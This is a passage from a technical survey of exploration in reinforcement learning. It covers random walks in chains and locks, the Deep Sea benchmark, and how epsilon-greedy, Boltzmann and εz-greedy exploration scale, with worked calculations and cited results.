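Let P₊ be the probability that a random action leads away from the goal, given that it changes the distance at all. Whitehead proves that if P₊ is greater than 1/2, the average search time grows exponentially with k, with base P₊/(1 − P₊). The time grows in proportion to k when P₊ is exactly 1/2, and more slowly when P₊ is below 1/2. In Thrun's chain P₊ is 2/3, so the base is 2.

Whitehead plots the search time for an agent that starts ten steps from the goal, with P₊ between 0.45 and 0.55. Solving his random walk for the case in which every action changes the distance, except where the outer edge blocks it, gives the following average numbers of steps:

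| P₊ | Furthest state is 50 steps away | Furthest state is 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.49 | 420 | 490 |
| 0.50 | 910 | 1,910 |
| 0.51 | 2,600 | 22,500 |
| 0.55 | 1.1 million | 2.5 × 10^10 |

The goal is ten steps away in every row, and the columns differ only in the size of the space the agent can wander in. At P₊ = 0.45 the agent drifts towards the goal and never sees most of that space, so doubling it makes no difference. At P₊ = 0.55 the agent drifts away from the goal and spends nearly all its time far from both the goal and the start. If no state were more than ten steps from the goal, the agent would need only about 250 steps at P₊ = 0.55.

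Short episodes are therefore an advantage here. An agent that returned to its starting point after every ten steps would reach the goal with probability 0.45^10 per episode, so it would need an average of about 2,900 episodes, or 29,000 steps, instead of 2.5 × 10^10. The expected number of steps then grows exponentially with the length of the solution rather than the depth of the environment. Whitehead also uses such restarts, but combines them with his outside critic, which makes the search time proportional to the length of the solution. A time limit can thus help a random walk that tends to drift away from the goal, though in Wen and Van Roy's corridor it is what makes the random walk fail. Its effect depends on how many spare steps it leaves and where the agent would otherwise have gone.

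Whitehead calls the search time "moderately exponential" in the number of states. The word "moderately" matters for environments that are wide as well as deep. The number of states in a two-dimensional grid of depth k is proportional to k², so a search time exponential in k is exponential only in the square root of the number of states, which still grows faster than any polynomial.

The theorem doesn't settle how often real tasks have P₊ above 1/2. Whitehead thinks many interesting problems probably do. His example is a robot that builds an engine by fitting parts together at random. The parts have to go on in roughly one order, so most of the robot's possible next steps are useless or make matters worse. He concedes that engine assembly lacks the regular structure his proof needs, but expects the result to carry over approximately. Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement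 Learning*, considers it clear that many problems belong to this class. The engine example is persuasive, but neither Whitehead nor Kakade measured P₊ in an actual task.

### Taking turns instead of choosing at random

Koenig and Simmons (1996) tested whether randomness makes the search so inefficient, since a random walk can repeat the same mistake many times in a row. In a study of search algorithms that choose each action as they go, they analysed edge counting, a rule that always takes the action the agent has taken least often in its current state. In the long run, the agent takes each action as often as it would in a random walk, but its choices are not random. Claude Shannon had used a version of this rule in the 1940s to make an electronic mouse explore a maze.

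Edge counting, which takes the actions in each state in turn, is no better than random action. In a reset chain of n states whose start offers only the forward action, it can need 3 × 2^(n−2) − 2 actions if it breaks ties unfavourably. In a "quicksand" chain, where more actions lead away from the goal than towards it, it can need 2^(n+1) − 3n − 1. The calculated averages for a random walk on the same chains are exactly the same, given two backward actions for each forward one in the quicksand chain.

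Edge counting keeps a record of what the agent has tried, but a record is not enough by itself. The agent uses only the counts for its current state, which don't reflect what lies beyond it. If the agent has gone back to the start five times and forward five times from some state, it treats the two actions as equal, even though one leads to well-explored states and the other to states with untried actions. The Q-learning agent that receives a reward of -1 for every action avoids this problem because its updates carry low values back from well-explored states to the actions that lead there.

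### A short path to every state is not enough

A natural measure of an environment's difficulty is its diameter, the largest average time needed to get from one state to another when using the fastest policy for each pair. Several directed algorithms have guarantees that assume a finite diameter. Liu and Brunskill (2018), in *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient*, point out that a small diameter is necessary but not sufficient for random exploration to be efficient. In a reset chain with states s₀ to s_n, the fastest policy gets from any state to any other in at most n steps, but a random walk needs on the order of 2^n steps to reach the end once.

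The important quantity for a random walk is its stationary distribution, the share of time it spends in each state in the long run. In the reset chain, the agent can reach state s_i only by advancing from the state before it, which it does half the time. It therefore spends half as much time in each state as in the one before, and the share of the i-th state is of order 1/2^i. If the last state of the corridor also allowed the agent to step back, a random walk there would spend an equal share of its time in every state, or 1/50 with 50 states.

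Kakade observes that a random walk in Thrun's chain "mixes" quickly, which means that its position soon stops depending on where it started. The walk is still rarely at the goal, because the distribution it settles into gives each state only half the weight of its left-hand neighbour, which leaves almost none for the goal.

Liu and Brunskill use the reset chain to explain why *Montezuma's Revenge* was so hard for agents with epsilon-greedy exploration. In this Atari game, the player guides an explorer through several rooms full of traps, and death returns the explorer to the starting point. They call such environments "trapdoor" domains. *Pong* and *Enduro* also restart, but they argue that play in these games resumes from places spread more evenly over the possible situations, so a restart does not undo the agent's progress in the same way. Their argument is an analogy based on rooms and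 lives, and they did not compute the game's stationary distribution.

### From the random walk to the lock

The example has changed in shape and purpose since 1991. Whitehead's theorem does not cover the lock because it requires every action to have an inverse, and no single action in a lock takes the agent from the start back to where it was before a reset. Whitehead wanted to show that a learner needs help from others, but later authors have cited him for the general point that undirected search can take exponential time.

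In 2002, Kakade and Langford used Thrun's chain to show a weakness of policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, in the direction that appears to increase the return. If the agent begins with a random policy and has never reached the goal, any sensible estimate of the gradient is zero. That is close to the gradient's true size, which is tiny, but it gives the agent no direction in which to change. Kakade and Langford conclude that every method that learns from episodes of its own current policy needs about 10^15 steps on the 50-state chain before it can improve at all. Learning from another policy that does reach the goal, and reweighting its episodes to correct for the difference, also fails because the weights would have to be exponentially large.

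Their algorithm avoids the wait by assuming the agent can start in many states. In the 50-state corridor, an agent that began each episode in a random state would start at the rewarded end once every 50 episodes on average. Simulators often allow this, but a robot in a building usually has to start where it is.

Kakade's 2003 thesis repeats the example with a horizon just long enough to reach the goal, so only one sequence of actions succeeds. With 50 states and three actions in each, the agent must make 49 correct choices, which takes an average of 3^49, or about 2.4 × 10^23, episodes. The wait was already exponential, and the short horizon makes it far longer. The thesis also proves bounds on sample complexity that are polynomial in the number of states and actions. The timeline *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis* credits Kakade with removing an assumption in earlier proofs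 about how quickly the environment mixes.

Strehl (2007), in *Probably Approximately Correct (PAC) exploration in reinforcement learning*, extended the polynomial guarantees to two new versions of an algorithm that builds a model of the environment, and to Delayed Q-learning, which doesn't build one. In his encyclopedia entry, Langford cites Kakade's thesis for the lower bound that applies to all algorithms and Strehl's for a comparison of the directed algorithms' guarantees. He uses the lock as his example of an environment where undirected exploration fails.

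## What changes when the way to the reward carries a small cost?

In the plain chains, an agent learns nothing until it finds the reward, so it keeps acting at random. If each step towards the reward has a small cost, the agent learns to avoid those steps before it finds the reward. Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, included this difficulty in a problem called Deep Sea, which has become a standard test of exploration.

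### The grid and the chest

Deep Sea is a grid of N rows and N columns, and the agent starts each episode in the top-left cell. Every action moves it down one row and one column to the left or right. (At the left edge, moving left means going straight down.) The episode ends after N actions. The bottom-right cell contains a chest, which the agent opens by choosing right once more there. The chest is equally likely to hold treasure, worth +1, or a bomb, worth −1, and its contents stay the same across episodes. Moving right from a cell on the diagonal gives a reward of −0.01/N, and moving left gives 0.

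The agent can move right by only one column per row, so after a single left move it cannot get back to the diagonal in that episode. To open the chest, it must move right N times in a row, for a total penalty of 0.01. Its return is then 0.99 if the chest holds treasure and −1.01 if it holds a bomb. An agent that always moves left has a return of 0.

The two actions are numbered 1 and 2, and a separate coin toss for each cell determines which one means right and which means left. The agent can reach only N(N + 1)/2 of the cells, or 1,275 when N is 50, so the environment is small enough to explore thoroughly.

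These details rule out several easy ways of solving the plain chains. A random walk easily succeeds in Wen and Van Roy's corridor if the episodes are long enough, but in Deep Sea every action moves the agent down a row, so it has no spare steps. Shuffling the action numbers makes an agent unlikely to succeed by favouring the same action everywhere. Such an agent can cross the corridor almost at once, for example if it breaks every tie by moving forward. In Deep Sea it opens the chest only if its favoured action happens to mean right in all N diagonal cells, which has probability (1/2)^N. Osband and colleagues also tried a version without shuffling, and noted that a neural network's random initial weights could easily give it the best policy there before it learned anything.

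Because the chest may hold a bomb, an agent that knows the rules but not the chest's contents expects an average reward of 0 from opening it. Its only reason to open the chest is to find out what is inside. Without the cost, the agent would be indifferent between the two actions and might still reach the chest by chance. The cost gives moving left the higher expected reward.

In later versions of the problem, the details differ. The chest in *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) always holds treasure, and *Uncertainty-sensitive Learning and Planning with Ensembles* (2019) penalizes every move to the right, even off the diagonal. Neither change affects the chance that an agent acting at random opens the chest.

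### Why 2^N episodes is the best case

An agent that chooses uniformly stays on the diagonal with probability 1/2 at each step, so it opens the chest with probability (1/2)^N per episode and takes 2^N episodes on average to do so. For N = 50 this is about 1.1 × 10^15, or a quadrillion. Osband and colleagues write "over a quintillion" when they introduce the problem, about a thousand times too many, but give the correct figure of 10^15 later in the paper.

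An epsilon-greedy agent takes longer. Suppose it uses Q-learning, starts with zero Q-values and breaks ties at random. When it first moves right from the starting cell, the Q-value of that action falls below zero, because the move has a cost and the agent has found no reward further down. The value of moving left is still exactly zero. The two actions are no longer tied, so from now on the agent moves right from this cell only when it explores, with probability ε/2. The same happens in every diagonal cell where it tries moving right. Once it has done so in the first k of them, it gets past all k with probability only (ε/2)^k. Averaging over how far the agent gets each time, the expected number of episodes until it opens the chest is

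$$2 + \frac{2}{\varepsilon} + \left(\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\right)^2 + \dots + \left(\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\right)^{N-1}$$

With ε = 1 the agent acts uniformly at random and the sum is exactly 2^N. Any smaller ε makes it larger.

| N | ε = 1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 350,000 | 5.4 × 10^11 |
| 20 | 1.0 million | 3.7 × 10^11 | 5.5 × 10^24 |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 4.2 × 10^29 | 5.9 × 10^63 |

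A cost of any size, even one billionth, would give the same figures, because epsilon-greedy selection depends only on which Q-value is higher. In Boltzmann selection, the size does matter. With N = 50, the two Q-values in a diagonal cell differ by at most 0.0002, and at a temperature of 1 the average wait is only about 0.5% longer than 2^50 episodes. At a temperature of 0.0001 and a learning rate of 1, it is about 2 × 10^45 episodes. The probability of moving right approaches 1/2 as the temperature rises but never exceeds it, so the best case is still 2^N episodes.

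Koenig and Simmons's agent explored systematically because every action had a reward of −1. In Deep Sea, the cost hinders exploration because it applies only to moving right. Moving left has a reward of zero, so its Q-value stays at zero however often the agent does it, and the untried actions never look better. Subtracting an extra 1 from the reward for both actions would fix this. Every episode lasts N steps, so every return would fall by exactly N and the best policy would stay the same. Zero initial values would then be optimistic. By Koenig and Simmons's argument, a greedy agent with a learning rate of 1 would open the chest after a number of episodes at most proportional to N³.

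### Agents that may never open the chest

Osband and colleagues also consider an agent that never explores on purpose and simply maximises the reward it expects from each episode, which they call pure exploitation. The agent knows the rules of Deep Sea but not which action number means left or right in each cell, or what the chest contains. In the first episode it has to guess, and each guess reveals which action means right in that cell. From the second episode on, it knows how to move left from the starting cell and always does so, because moving right has a cost and the chest is worth 0 on average. It therefore opens the chest only if all N of its guesses in the first episode move it right, which has probability (1/2)^N. Without the cost, the same agent would keep breaking ties at random and open the chest after 2^N episodes on average.

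Rewarding an agent for gathering information doesn't help if the agent looks only one step ahead. Osband and colleagues describe an agent that takes an action only if it expects a high reward or expects to learn something useful from the immediate result. They call this "myopic exploration", a term Dann and colleagues use for epsilon-greedy and similar methods. One-step information seeking works well in bandit problems, where actions have no delayed consequences, because the agent stops trying actions it knows are bad.

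In Deep Sea, the agent's first action in the starting cell, whichever it is, reveals where both actions lead and what they cost. Moving right would then give the agent no new information at that step, so it moves left and saves 0.01/N. It ignores the fact that moving right is the only way to reach cells it has less information about.

Edge counting, which takes the least-used action in the current state, also doesn't plan ahead, but it ignores the cost. It moves right on every second visit to each diagonal cell, so it does open the chest within 2^N episodes.

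### Deep exploration

Osband and colleagues define **deep exploration** as exploration that considers both the information an action gives immediately and how the action positions the agent to learn more later. They credit Kearns and Singh (2002) with identifying that learning in polynomial time requires exploring over several steps.

In Deep Sea, the agent loses 0.01 on a trip to the chest, and the chest's expected reward is zero. But half the time the chest holds treasure, and the agent can then collect 0.99 in every later episode. Even if only one episode remains after the trip, the expected gain is 0.495, nearly fifty times the loss. A single move to the right looks like a loss, so to see this gain the agent has to consider all N moves together, along with what it could do afterwards.

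Osband and colleagues tabulate the average number of episodes that each of six approaches needs to learn the best policy. Θ(N) means the number grows in proportion to N, and Θ(2^N) means it grows in proportion to 2^N.

| Approach | Average number of episodes |
|---|---|
| Best possible | Θ(N) |
| Pure exploitation | ∞ |
| One-step information seeking | ∞ |
| Undirected exploration | Θ(2^N) |
| Optimistic | Θ(N) |
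| Randomised | Θ(N) |

The fastest agent moves right wherever it knows how and guesses everywhere else. A wrong guess spoils the episode but reveals which action moves right. Osband and colleagues calculate that this agent needs at most N episodes and (N + 1)/2 on average. Counting the last guess, which opens the chest, adds at most one episode to either figure. This strategy is specific to Deep Sea, but an optimistic agent behaves the same way by following a general rule. It assumes that the chest holds treasure until it finds out otherwise, so it moves right whenever it can. The randomised agent picks one plausible set of Q-values at random before each episode and follows it to the end. Half the time these values include treasure and the agent behaves like an optimist, so on average it learns the best policy within 2N episodes.

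For pure exploitation and one-step information seeking, the paper's text gives the average number of episodes as Θ(2^N), but its table lists it as infinite. The table is correct, because an agent of either kind never tries for the chest again if it misses it in the first episode.

The 2^N entry for undirected exploration is accurate for Boltzmann selection at a fixed temperature, because the whole path costs 0.01 whatever the size of the grid. For epsilon-greedy with a fixed ε below 1, the time grows like (2/ε)^N, so 2^N is only a lower bound. *Delightful Exploration* (Osband, 2026) states it as a lower bound.

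### Experiments with tables

Osband and colleagues tested three directed algorithms on Deep Sea. Their own, randomised least-squares value iteration (RLSVI), fits Q-values to past data after adding random noise to the rewards. PSRL samples a model of the environment from its posterior distribution before each episode, and UCRL2 plans with the most favourable model consistent with its data. On a 10 by 10 grid, averaged over five runs with treasure and five with a bomb, PSRL had the lowest regret, followed by RLSVI and then UCRL2. All three used settings suited to a deterministic environment; PSRL and UCRL2, for instance, counted every observation ten times. Osband and colleagues say that these adjustments reduce the learning time but don't change how fast it grows with N.

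Osband and colleagues also measured how learning time grows with the size of the grid. They defined learning time as the first episode at which the average regret per episode is 0.5 or less. Each episode in which the agent misses the treasure adds 0.99 to its regret, so the learning time is about twice the number of episodes in which it misses.

The known regret bounds suggest that learning time grows like N^5 for RLSVI and PSRL and like N^7 for UCRL2. The measured times largely agreed, except that PSRL's grew more slowly than its bound suggests. Ignoring constant factors, N^5 is larger than 2^N until N reaches 23, and N^7 is larger until N reaches 37, so the bounds imply an advantage over random action only on fairly large grids.

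*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) compares two algorithms that choose actions with Boltzmann probabilities. Soft Q-learning computes these probabilities from estimated values alone. K-learning adds to each action's reward a bonus that shrinks as the agent repeats the action, and it changes the temperature on a schedule. In the paper's version of Deep Sea, which also penalizes moving right, K-learning performed well on large grids, but soft Q-learning did not.

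An algorithm with a polynomial guarantee can still perform poorly at the sizes people test. In *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*, O'Donoghue (2018) ran several directed algorithms on Deep Sea at depths of 10 and 30. PSRL did best at depth 10 and K-learning at depth 30. Two optimistic algorithms, UCRL2 and UCBVI, performed poorly because they were very slow to narrow the range of plausible models.

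### Experiments with linear features

RLSVI can also represent Q-values as weighted sums of features, as least-squares value iteration does. *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and Wen, 2014) first tests this on a 50-state chain where moving right has no cost but fails with probability 1/50. RLSVI learned the best policy in about 500 episodes, whereas undirected exploration would need at least 10^15.

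For Deep Sea, Osband and colleagues gave each row of the grid its own M random features. They chose the features so that some set of weights reproduces the true Q-values exactly, whether the chest holds treasure or a bomb. With N = 50 and M = 50, RLSVI's regret per episode fell towards zero long before an undirected agent would be expected to open the chest once. The regret came mainly from the runs with treasure, because an agent loses nothing by ignoring a chest that holds a bomb. The later tests therefore used only treasure.

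The learning time grew roughly with the square of N, so doubling the side of the grid made learning take about four times as long. The same doubling squares the number of episodes a random agent needs to reach the reward. The learning time also grew in proportion to M until M reached about 2N, and much more slowly after that. A row has at most N cells with two actions each, so 2N independent features are enough to represent any Q-values in it.

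RLSVI can fail when its features are inaccurate. On a grid with N = 20, Osband and colleagues added random errors to the features, so that with few features no set of weights gave exactly the right Q-values. Over 5,000 episodes, RLSVI worked with small errors but not with large ones. With 40 features per row, the errors made little difference because that many random features can represent any Q-values in the row.

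They also added noise to the rewards the agent observed. When RLSVI's own noise was too weak by comparison, some runs settled on a bad policy early and never opened the chest. Too much RLSVI noise slowed learning, but the agent still succeeded.

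## Can a better exploration rate, temperature or repeated action solve the problem?

When an agent never finds the reward, a programmer will usually try adjusting its exploration first. The agent can explore more often, weigh the Q-values differently, explore less over time, or repeat each random action for several steps. In the lock, the first three adjustments can make the search far longer, and none makes it reliably faster than guessing. Repetition can make it much faster if the same action keeps leading towards the reward.

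### The exploration rate

If the greedy action is wrong at each of m steps in a row, an epsilon-greedy agent takes the correct action at all of them with probability (ε/|A|)^m. *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto, 2020) points out that every other sequence of m exploratory actions is equally likely. Changing ε therefore changes the probability of all exploratory sequences of a given length equally, and cannot favour the useful one.

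In the plain lock, where all Q-values are zero, the average wait reaches (|A|/ε)^m episodes only if the agent breaks every tie in favor of a wrong action. With a small decoy reward in the wrong place, the average wait is that long however the agent breaks ties.

Suppose a lock requires ten correct choices in a row, each between two actions. A wrong choice gives a reward of 0.01 and ends the episode, returning the agent to the start. Opening the lock gives 1. With γ = 0.99, the full path is worth 0.99^9, or about 0.91, from the start, so the best policy is to open the lock. But the agent doesn't know about the reward of 1 until it first opens the lock. In each state, the wrong choice gives 0.01 immediately, while a right choice followed by a wrong one gives 0.01 a step later, which is worth only 0.0099. Once the agent has tried the wrong choice in every state, that choice is therefore the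 greedy one in each. From then on, ε-greedy takes an average of (2/ε)^10 episodes to open the lock, compared with 2^10 for uniformly random actions.

| ε | Average wait once the decoy is greedy everywhere | Episodes that open the lock once the Q-values are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 million | 5.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.0 × 10^13 | 60% |
| 0.01 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 95% |

No single value of ε does well in both columns. The programmer could set ε to 1 until the first success and then lower it, since Q-learning can learn the best policy from random behaviour. This combines the best entry in each column, but the first success still takes 2^m episodes on average for a lock with m choices.

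Dabney and colleagues illustrate the same weakness in an open grid, where the greedy policy walks straight down from the top. When ε was 0.5 or less, the agent rarely left a narrow band around that path. Even at ε = 1, it took many steps to reach the bottom corners.

A decoy can also be almost as good as the best policy. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) describes an environment with T steps in which always going left returns T and always going right returns T − 1. An agent that has settled on going right must change all T actions to do better, so Dann and colleagues' bound for epsilon-greedy is proportional to A^T. This bound may overstate the difficulty, because going left gives a reward of 1 at every step and the agent could learn it one step at a time. The bound is large because the analysis cannot rule out that the agent settles on going right first.

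### The temperature

Boltzmann selection takes the size of the difference into account. If the needed action looks worse than the only alternative by Δ, the agent takes it with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta/\tau}}$$

In the lock with the decoy of 0.01, Δ is at most 0.01, so at a temperature of 0.1 the agent takes the right action at least 47.5% of the time in each state. It needs at most about 1,700 episodes on average to first open the lock, compared with 10^13 for epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1. Once the agent has learned the correct Q-values, the right action's Q-value is higher by at least 0.9 in every state, and the agent opens the lock in 99.9% of episodes.

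This works because 0.1 is well above the decoy's value and well below the treasure's. A programmer who doesn't know the rewards in advance cannot count on finding such a temperature, and there may not be one. Suppose that, without discounting, a wrong choice gives 1 in the first state, 0.9 in the second, and so on down to 0.1 in the tenth, while opening the lock gives 1.1. Until the agent has opened the lock, each step forward appears to reduce its total reward by 0.1. Afterwards, the right action looks better by 0.1 in the first state, 0.2 in the second, and so on up to 1 in the last.

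| τ | Probability of a right choice while searching | Average wait in episodes | Episodes that open the lock once the Q-values are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.475 | 1,700 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 0.378 | 17,000 | 27% |
| 0.1 | 0.269 | 505,000 | 60% |
| 0.05 | 0.119 | 1.7 × 10^9 | 86% |
| 0.02 | 0.007 | 5.5 × 10^21 | 99% |

A temperature high enough to find the reward makes the agent act too randomly to collect it reliably afterwards. Starting with a high temperature and lowering it later avoids this conflict, but even at an infinite temperature, where all actions are equally likely, the agent needs 1,024 episodes on average to find the reward, and each additional choice doubles that number.

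### Boltzmann exploration can fail with a single state

Cooling also carries a risk that doesn't depend on long paths. It arises even in a multi-armed bandit, a problem with one state and several actions, or arms, each with an unknown average reward. *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two arms. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 1 with probability 0.5 + Δ and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is higher by Δ.

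Let Δ be 0.1. Suppose the agent tries each arm once and then uses Boltzmann selection on the average rewards so far, with temperature 1/(4 ln t) in round t. With probability 0.4, the better arm gives a reward of 0 on its first trial. Its average is then 0, while the other arm's is 0.5, so the agent picks the better arm in round t with probability 1/(1 + t²). This probability shrinks so fast that the agent has a 68% chance of never picking the better arm again. So in at least 27% of runs, the agent loses an expected 0.1 per round forever.

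Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that this kind of failure occurs whenever the inverse temperature, 1/τ, exceeds 2 ln t from the start. Slower cooling doesn't solve the problem, because even an agent that knew both averages exactly would need an inverse temperature of roughly (ln t)/Δ, or 10 ln t here, to keep its regret logarithmic in the number of rounds, which is the best achievable rate. A temperature that only falls is therefore either too low early on or too high later.

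"Boltzmann Exploration Done Right" gives a temperature schedule that keeps regret low. The schedule holds the temperature at 1 for a long initial phase and then drops it abruptly. But the programmer has to know both the total number of rounds and Δ, the gap between the average rewards of the best and second-best arms. With two arms, Δ = 0.1 and a million rounds, the initial phase lasts about 120,000 rounds. The paper concludes that ordinary Boltzmann exploration is no more effective than epsilon-greedy for keeping regret low.

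This happens because the selection rule ignores how uncertain each estimate is. Boltzmann selection is equivalent to adding random noise from the Gumbel distribution to every estimate and choosing the arm with the highest total. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues scale each arm's noise by 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried that arm, so the noise shrinks with more trials. This achieves close to the best regret rate without knowledge of Δ. This version is directed exploration because it uses counts. *Almost Boltzmann Exploration* (2019) instead inserts increasingly long phases of pure exploration between the Boltzmann phases, which also makes the regret nearly logarithmic.

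In a bandit, every arm is one action away, so occasional random choices are enough to correct a wrong estimate. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), epsilon-greedy has regret of order T^(2/3) over T rounds of a bandit problem, which is worse than the best possible √T but still useful. In a lock, its regret is exponential in the horizon. Phases of pure exploration don't work in the lock either, because an agent acting uniformly at random opens it only once in 2^m attempts on average. Counting the actions tried in the current state also doesn't work if the agent uses the counts as edge counting does.

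### Exploring less over time

Many programs start with a high ε or temperature and lower it gradually. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, worked out when this leads to the best policy. They call a rule "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration" (GLIE) if the agent takes each action infinitely often in every state it visits infinitely often, and its choices become greedy in the limit.

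Their theorem concerns SARSA(0), a relative of Q-learning that updates each entry with the value of the action the agent takes next, instead of the highest value available. The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and that the learning rate shrinks suitably. Under these conditions, if the rule is GLIE, the Q-values converge to the true ones and the agent's behaviour converges to an optimal policy. Q-learning with a GLIE rule converges in the same sense.

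Becoming greedy matters because if an agent keeps exploring, its future random actions can change which action is best now. In a three-state example with γ = 0.9, the best action in one state is worth 75.8 without exploration, and the alternative is worth 74.9. If half of all actions are exploratory, the first action is worth only 58.6 and the alternative becomes better, at 58.8.

One GLIE rule is epsilon-greedy with ε = c/n(s), where n(s) counts the visits to the current state and c is between 0 and 1. Because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum, the agent takes every action infinitely often. But the sum grows very slowly. With two actions and c = 0.9, the agent makes about 0.45 ln n non-greedy choices on average in n visits, which is fewer than ten in a billion visits.

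In the lock with a decoy, the agent must make a non-greedy choice to get past the first state. After a billion episodes, it has reached the second state about ten times on average. The wait for a single non-greedy choice is usually short, but the probability of having made none in n visits falls only like n^(−0.45). About one agent in a hundred has made no such choice after 36,000 visits, and the average wait is infinite. The theorem still holds for this agent. The proof requires only that the number of exploratory choices grow without limit, however slowly, so it gives no bound on the time before the agent finds the reward.

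### Recent regret bounds for Q-learning

Two recent papers bound how long plain Q-learning takes. Nanda and Chen (2025), in *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies*, study an agent that acts uniformly at random with probability ε and otherwise uses Boltzmann selection. They assume only that some policy can take the agent from every state to every other, which is true of a lock that restarts. The number of steps needed for an average error of at most ξ in the Q-values grows like 1/ξ², similar to the rate for learning from a fixed random policy.

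Another factor of their bound, (|A|/ε)^(4r+2), is exponential in r, the number of steps within which the agent can get from any state to any other. In the lock with ten choices, r is 10, so with ε = 0.1 the factor is 20^42, or about 4 × 10^54. This is far more than the 10^13 episodes calculated above because the bound covers the worst case and isn't tight, but both numbers grow exponentially with the length of the path.

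Singh, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation*, bound the regret of Q-learning over N steps of one unbroken run. At each step, they compare the best return available from the agent's current state with the return the agent goes on to collect. They analyze a smoothed version of epsilon-greedy, which uses Boltzmann selection with a falling temperature where the standard version would choose greedily. When ε falls like n^(−0.1) with the step number n, the regret bound grows at a rate that can be made arbitrarily close to N^(9/10).

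With regret of order N^(9/10), the average loss per step shrinks like N^(−1/10), so halving it takes about 1,000 times as many steps. Directed methods with regret of order √N need only four times as many. Singh, Chandak and colleagues leave open whether epsilon-greedy Q-learning can match the N^(2/3) regret that epsilon-greedy exploration achieves in bandits.

Their bound for pure Boltzmann selection depends on the gap, the smallest difference in value between the best action and a worse one in any state. One term grows like N^(1 − b·gap/2), where b sets how fast the temperature falls. The theorem requires b to be at most (1 − γ)/8 if rewards are between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 and a gap of 0.1, the exponent is 0.9994 at best, so the term's average per step would take about 10^481 steps to halve. The agent may do better than the bound, but the theorem guarantees almost nothing when the gap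 is small.

These results are consistent with the exponential examples. A regret of N^(9/10) means that the agent eventually behaves almost optimally, but the theorems require the agent to keep visiting every state. For Boltzmann selection, each state's long-run share of the agent's time must stay above a fixed positive number, whatever the Q-values and however low the temperature. The lock violates this condition because, if the Q-values favour the wrong choice and the temperature is close to zero, the agent almost never leaves the start, so the later states' shares can be arbitrarily small.

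The conditions for the smoothed rule also exclude the lock. The paper's general framework limits how fast the share of visits to the least-visited state and action may shrink. At the settings that give the N^(9/10) bound, this share must not shrink faster than about n^(−0.13). If the greedy choice is wrong throughout, the share of the m-th right choice in a row shrinks like n^(−0.1m). For two choices in a row, that is n^(−0.2), which is already too fast.

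Even in an environment that meets the conditions, the constant in front of N^(9/10) can be exponential in the size of the environment. Suppose that at each of the m choices in a lock, the agent has a one in ten chance of moving forward whatever it does. The agent then keeps visiting every state, but it may spend only about 10^(−m) of its steps in the last one, and the constant grows as this fraction shrinks. Regret cannot exceed N here, so a bound of C·N^(9/10), where C is the constant, is informative only once N is larger than C^10. If C is 1,000, that takes 10^30 steps. The N^(9/10) rate describes how regret grows in a fixed environment as the run gets longer, while the exponential examples concern how the search time grows with the size of the environment.

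### Repeating the same action

Dabney and colleagues instead change how long each random action lasts. They argue that epsilon-greedy is inefficient mainly because it lacks persistence, since each random action is unrelated to the one before. In their version, εz-greedy (pronounced "easy-greedy"), the agent still explores with probability ε, but it then draws both an action and a duration, and repeats the action for that many steps. The probability of a duration of n steps is proportional to 1/n², so most repetitions are short but a few are very long. Because a duration can be a single step, every sequence of actions still has a positive probability.

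Repeating an exploratory action for a random duration removes the exponential wait in a plain chain where the same action always advances. The agent can cross m states if it explores at the first step, draws the forward action, and draws a duration of at least m. These events have probabilities ε, 1/2 and about 0.61/m, so the average wait is at most about 3.3m/ε episodes. The agent needs to explore only once instead of m times, so a decoy along the way makes no difference.

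| Steps to the reward (m) | Uniformly random actions | εz-greedy, ε = 0.1, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 310 |
| 20 | 1.0 million | 640 |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 1,630 |

Long repetitions take up much of the agent's time. With no upper limit, the average duration would be infinite. Dabney and colleagues capped each repetition at 10,000 steps in most experiments, which gives an average of about six. In a long run with ε = 0.1, such an agent spends about 40% of its steps exploring, compared with 10% for ordinary epsilon-greedy. Dabney and colleagues also compared several duration distributions on a chain where the agent can stop at any state and larger rewards lie further along. Agents whose repetitions were usually short rarely reached the larger rewards, while agents that used a uniform distribution over very long durations had almost no time left to use what they had learned.

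The first tests of εz-greedy used four small problems: Deep Sea with unshuffled actions, a 23 by 23 grid, a car that must rock its way out of a valley, and a pole that the agent must swing upright. Each gives a positive reward only at or near the goal. εz-greedy learned much faster than epsilon-greedy on all four. In the grid, the goal was placed away from the walls and in a different row and column from the start, so that no single repeated action could reach it.

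They then added it to two neural-network agents, R2D2 and Rainbow, and tested them on 57 Atari games. The results for R2D2 after 30 billion frames, averaged over three runs, are below. A score of 0 is random play and 1 is human play. The human gap is the average shortfall from human level, counting games above that level as zero.

| R2D2 agent | Median score | Human gap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard version | 16.4 | 0.102 |
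| With a reward for novelty | 11.1 | 0.151 |
| Following one of eight Q-estimates per episode | 16.6 | 0.096 |
| With εz-greedy | 17.8 | 0.077 |

The novelty reward often did better than εz-greedy on the games where exploration is hardest, but it lowered the agent's scores considerably on the others. With Rainbow, replacing epsilon-greedy with εz-greedy raised the median score only from 2.26 to 2.30, which is weak evidence of an improvement with five runs. These scores are from 2020 and are now useful mainly for comparing exploration methods.

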